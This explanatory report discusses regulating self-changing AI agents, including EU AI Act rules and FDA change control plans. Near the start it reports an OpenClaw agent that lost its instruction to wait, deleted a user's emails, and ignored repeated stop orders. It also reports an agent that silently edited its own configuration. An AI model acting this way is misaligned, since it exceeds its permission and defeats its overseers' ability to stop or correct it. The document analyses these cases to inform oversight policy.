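An agent can also lose instructions without anybody editing them. In the OpenClaw email incident, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, had told the agent to suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she said so. In a post that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog, she explained that this had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software shortens its record of the conversation to make room. The shortened record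 left out her instruction. A guide to OpenClaw's memory by VelvetShark adds that the instruction existed only in the chat, not in a saved file. Compaction changes the text the model reads but not its weights.

Fortune (2026) reported that the agent had worked on the test inbox for weeks, so a longer test of the same kind would probably not have helped, and Yue needed to test it on a larger inbox. She also couldn't stop it remotely. A screenshot shows her ordering it to stop three times in three minutes while it carried on, and she had to run to the computer. Fortune reported that the agent deleted her entire inbox, while the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, mentions hundreds of emails.

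Sheth and colleagues also cite a report that an OpenClaw agent scheduled a nightly job that added instructions to the agent's own configuration file, and that nobody noticed for two weeks. Their only source is CrewClaw, so it is weak evidence. They describe add-ons that let OpenClaw agents change their own configurations, prompts and memory without asking the user.

These agents are not fully open-ended. The email agent had one assigned task, and an agent that edits its instructions doesn't necessarily keep producing things that are new and learnable. But an open-ended agent built from the same parts could also change in all these ways.

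Even a component that stays the same can become unsafe when something it depends on changes. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a think-tank paper, gives the example of a hospital where one AI system scores patients' risk before surgery. A second system uses these scores to set how readily it raises an alarm after surgery. If an update changes how the first system scores patients, the second may get worse at detecting emergencies even though nobody has changed it.

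### The EU's exception for systems that learn

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for AI systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that rank job applicants. Before release, the provider must complete a conformity assessment to check that the system meets them. In seven of the eight areas on the Act's main list of high-risk uses, providers do this assessment themselves.

A system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the first assessment did not foresee or plan for, and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Article 43(4) makes an exception for systems that continue to learn after release. A change to such a system doesn't count as substantial if the provider had already determined it at the first assessment and included it in the technical documentation.

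Under Annex IV of the Act, this documentation must describe the planned changes in detail and explain how the system will keep meeting the requirements. It must also include signed and dated test reports that cover these changes. Recital 128, which explains the exception, describes learning as automatically adapting how a system carries out its functions. A system that gives itself an entirely new function seems to fall outside that description.

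The requirements for high-risk systems don't apply yet. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council adopted Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which postponed the requirements but left the exception for learning systems unchanged. The requirements will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems for uses such as hiring and law enforcement, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) explains. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. The requirements will generally cover systems released before these dates only if their designs change significantly afterwards.

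*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act doesn't specify how precisely providers must define the planned changes. CERRE describes an employer that regularly retrains a hiring system on the latest twelve months of applications, which may change how the system's accuracy differs between demographic groups. Whether this requires a new assessment depends partly on which changes the provider planned for in the first one. Providers can reduce the need for reassessment by planning for a wide range of changes, but they have to show that the system will remain compliant across that range.

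The exception fits general-purpose agents poorly. CERRE notes that general-purpose systems usually have no initial assessment to compare a change against. An agent might also take on, on its own, a high-risk task that nobody deployed it for, and the Act doesn't make clear who would be responsible. Many agents would not need an assessment at all, because tasks such as tidying an inbox aren't on the list of high-risk uses.

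### The FDA's change control plans

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more detailed procedure for medical devices. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan when it applies to sell an AI-enabled device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes described in it without applying again for each one. The latest guidance, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan include:

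- a description of the planned changes
- the methods for developing, testing and introducing them
- an assessment of their impact

A plan can cover updates that the software makes automatically, according to the National Law Review. But in its 2024 draft guidance for medical devices in general, quoted by the law firm King & Spalding, the FDA asked for "only a few, specific modifications that can be verified and validated". A plan also doesn't give blanket permission for autonomous learning or new intended uses, according to *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring*.

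Fibresolve, a device that helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease, received an update under such a plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes the conditions. The updated device had to meet the same targets as the original for sensitivity (the share of patients with the disease that it detects) and specificity (the share of people without the disease that it correctly rules out). No patient could appear in both the training and test data. The developers also had to confirm that the update was not inferior to the previous version for subgroups of patients.

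The fixed targets are important because comparing each version only with the one before can allow a slow decline. Suppose an update passes if its sensitivity is at most two points below the previous version's. A device that starts at 90% could fall to 80% in five updates and pass every time. A fixed overall target limits this decline for patients as a whole, but sensitivity could still fall for a small subgroup.

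Few manufacturers have used these plans. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that only 43 of the 794 AI-enabled devices authorised from 2023 to 2025 had one. According to the study it covers, the barriers to using them are still unidentified. Regulators therefore have limited experience even with changes that manufacturers can describe in advance.

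### Which changes can a plan cover?

Both the EU exception and the FDA's plans suit bounded changes that developers can measure with a stated test. The developers of an open-ended process can't list in advance what it will produce, because they run it to find things that nobody foresaw. They could write a plan broad enough to let an agent create any tool it finds useful, but they would then have to show that every tool would be safe.

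In principle, a plan could still cover some unforeseen products. Nobody predicted the packing methods that FunSearch found, but a simple program can check that every item fits and count the bins. A plan could allow any method that passes this check, as long as it runs in isolation and can only return a packing.

| Change | What developers can describe in advance | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain a diagnostic device on more patients | The data, the training method and the device's purpose | Sensitivity and specificity on new patients |
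| Find a new way to pack bins | The task, but not the method | Check the packing and count the bins |
| Let an agent invent tools and choose how to use them | Little beyond the limits on its access | No single test covers every use |

Developers foresee neither the packing methods nor the agent's tools, but they can write one test in advance that covers every packing method. If they can't write such a test for a process, they have to test each change as it happens or approve each product separately.

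### Testing every change

Sheth and colleagues recommend continuous evaluation, with benchmarks that change with the system and attempts to find weaknesses in the whole process. This could require a lot of testing. To be 95% confident that an agent causes harm in fewer than 1 in 1,000 sessions, testers need about 3,000 sessions without harm, because 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 5%. If the agent changes every night and the testers start over each time, they need more than a million sessions a year.

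Testers could save work by repeating only the tests whose results a change might affect. CERRE notes that EU guidance on product rules already lets manufacturers do this. But it is hard to know what a change to an AI model will affect, because training on a narrow task can change its answers to unrelated questions.

Testers also have to finish before each change takes effect, or people will be using an untested version. They need tests that the system can't recognise and adapt to. Somebody has to write new tests as the system gains new abilities, but the testers should also keep some old ones so that they can compare versions. They also need a reliable way to stop the agent and restore an earlier version, which Yue did not have when she sent her messages.

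### Approving each product

Developers can avoid much of this work by keeping the process in a sandbox and releasing only selected artifacts, each frozen and submitted for approval like any other product. Regulators similarly approve new drugs without having to predict what a laboratory will discover. Only the packing method that people wanted to use would need approval, no matter how many FunSearch tried. The AI Act already exempts most research and development before release, although CERRE notes that this exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions.

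Approving products separately lets the search remain open-ended, but it delays their use and doesn't prevent harm during the search, such as an agent escaping from its sandbox. If the product is an agent that keeps rewriting itself after release, the approval covers only its first version, and every later change needs testing.
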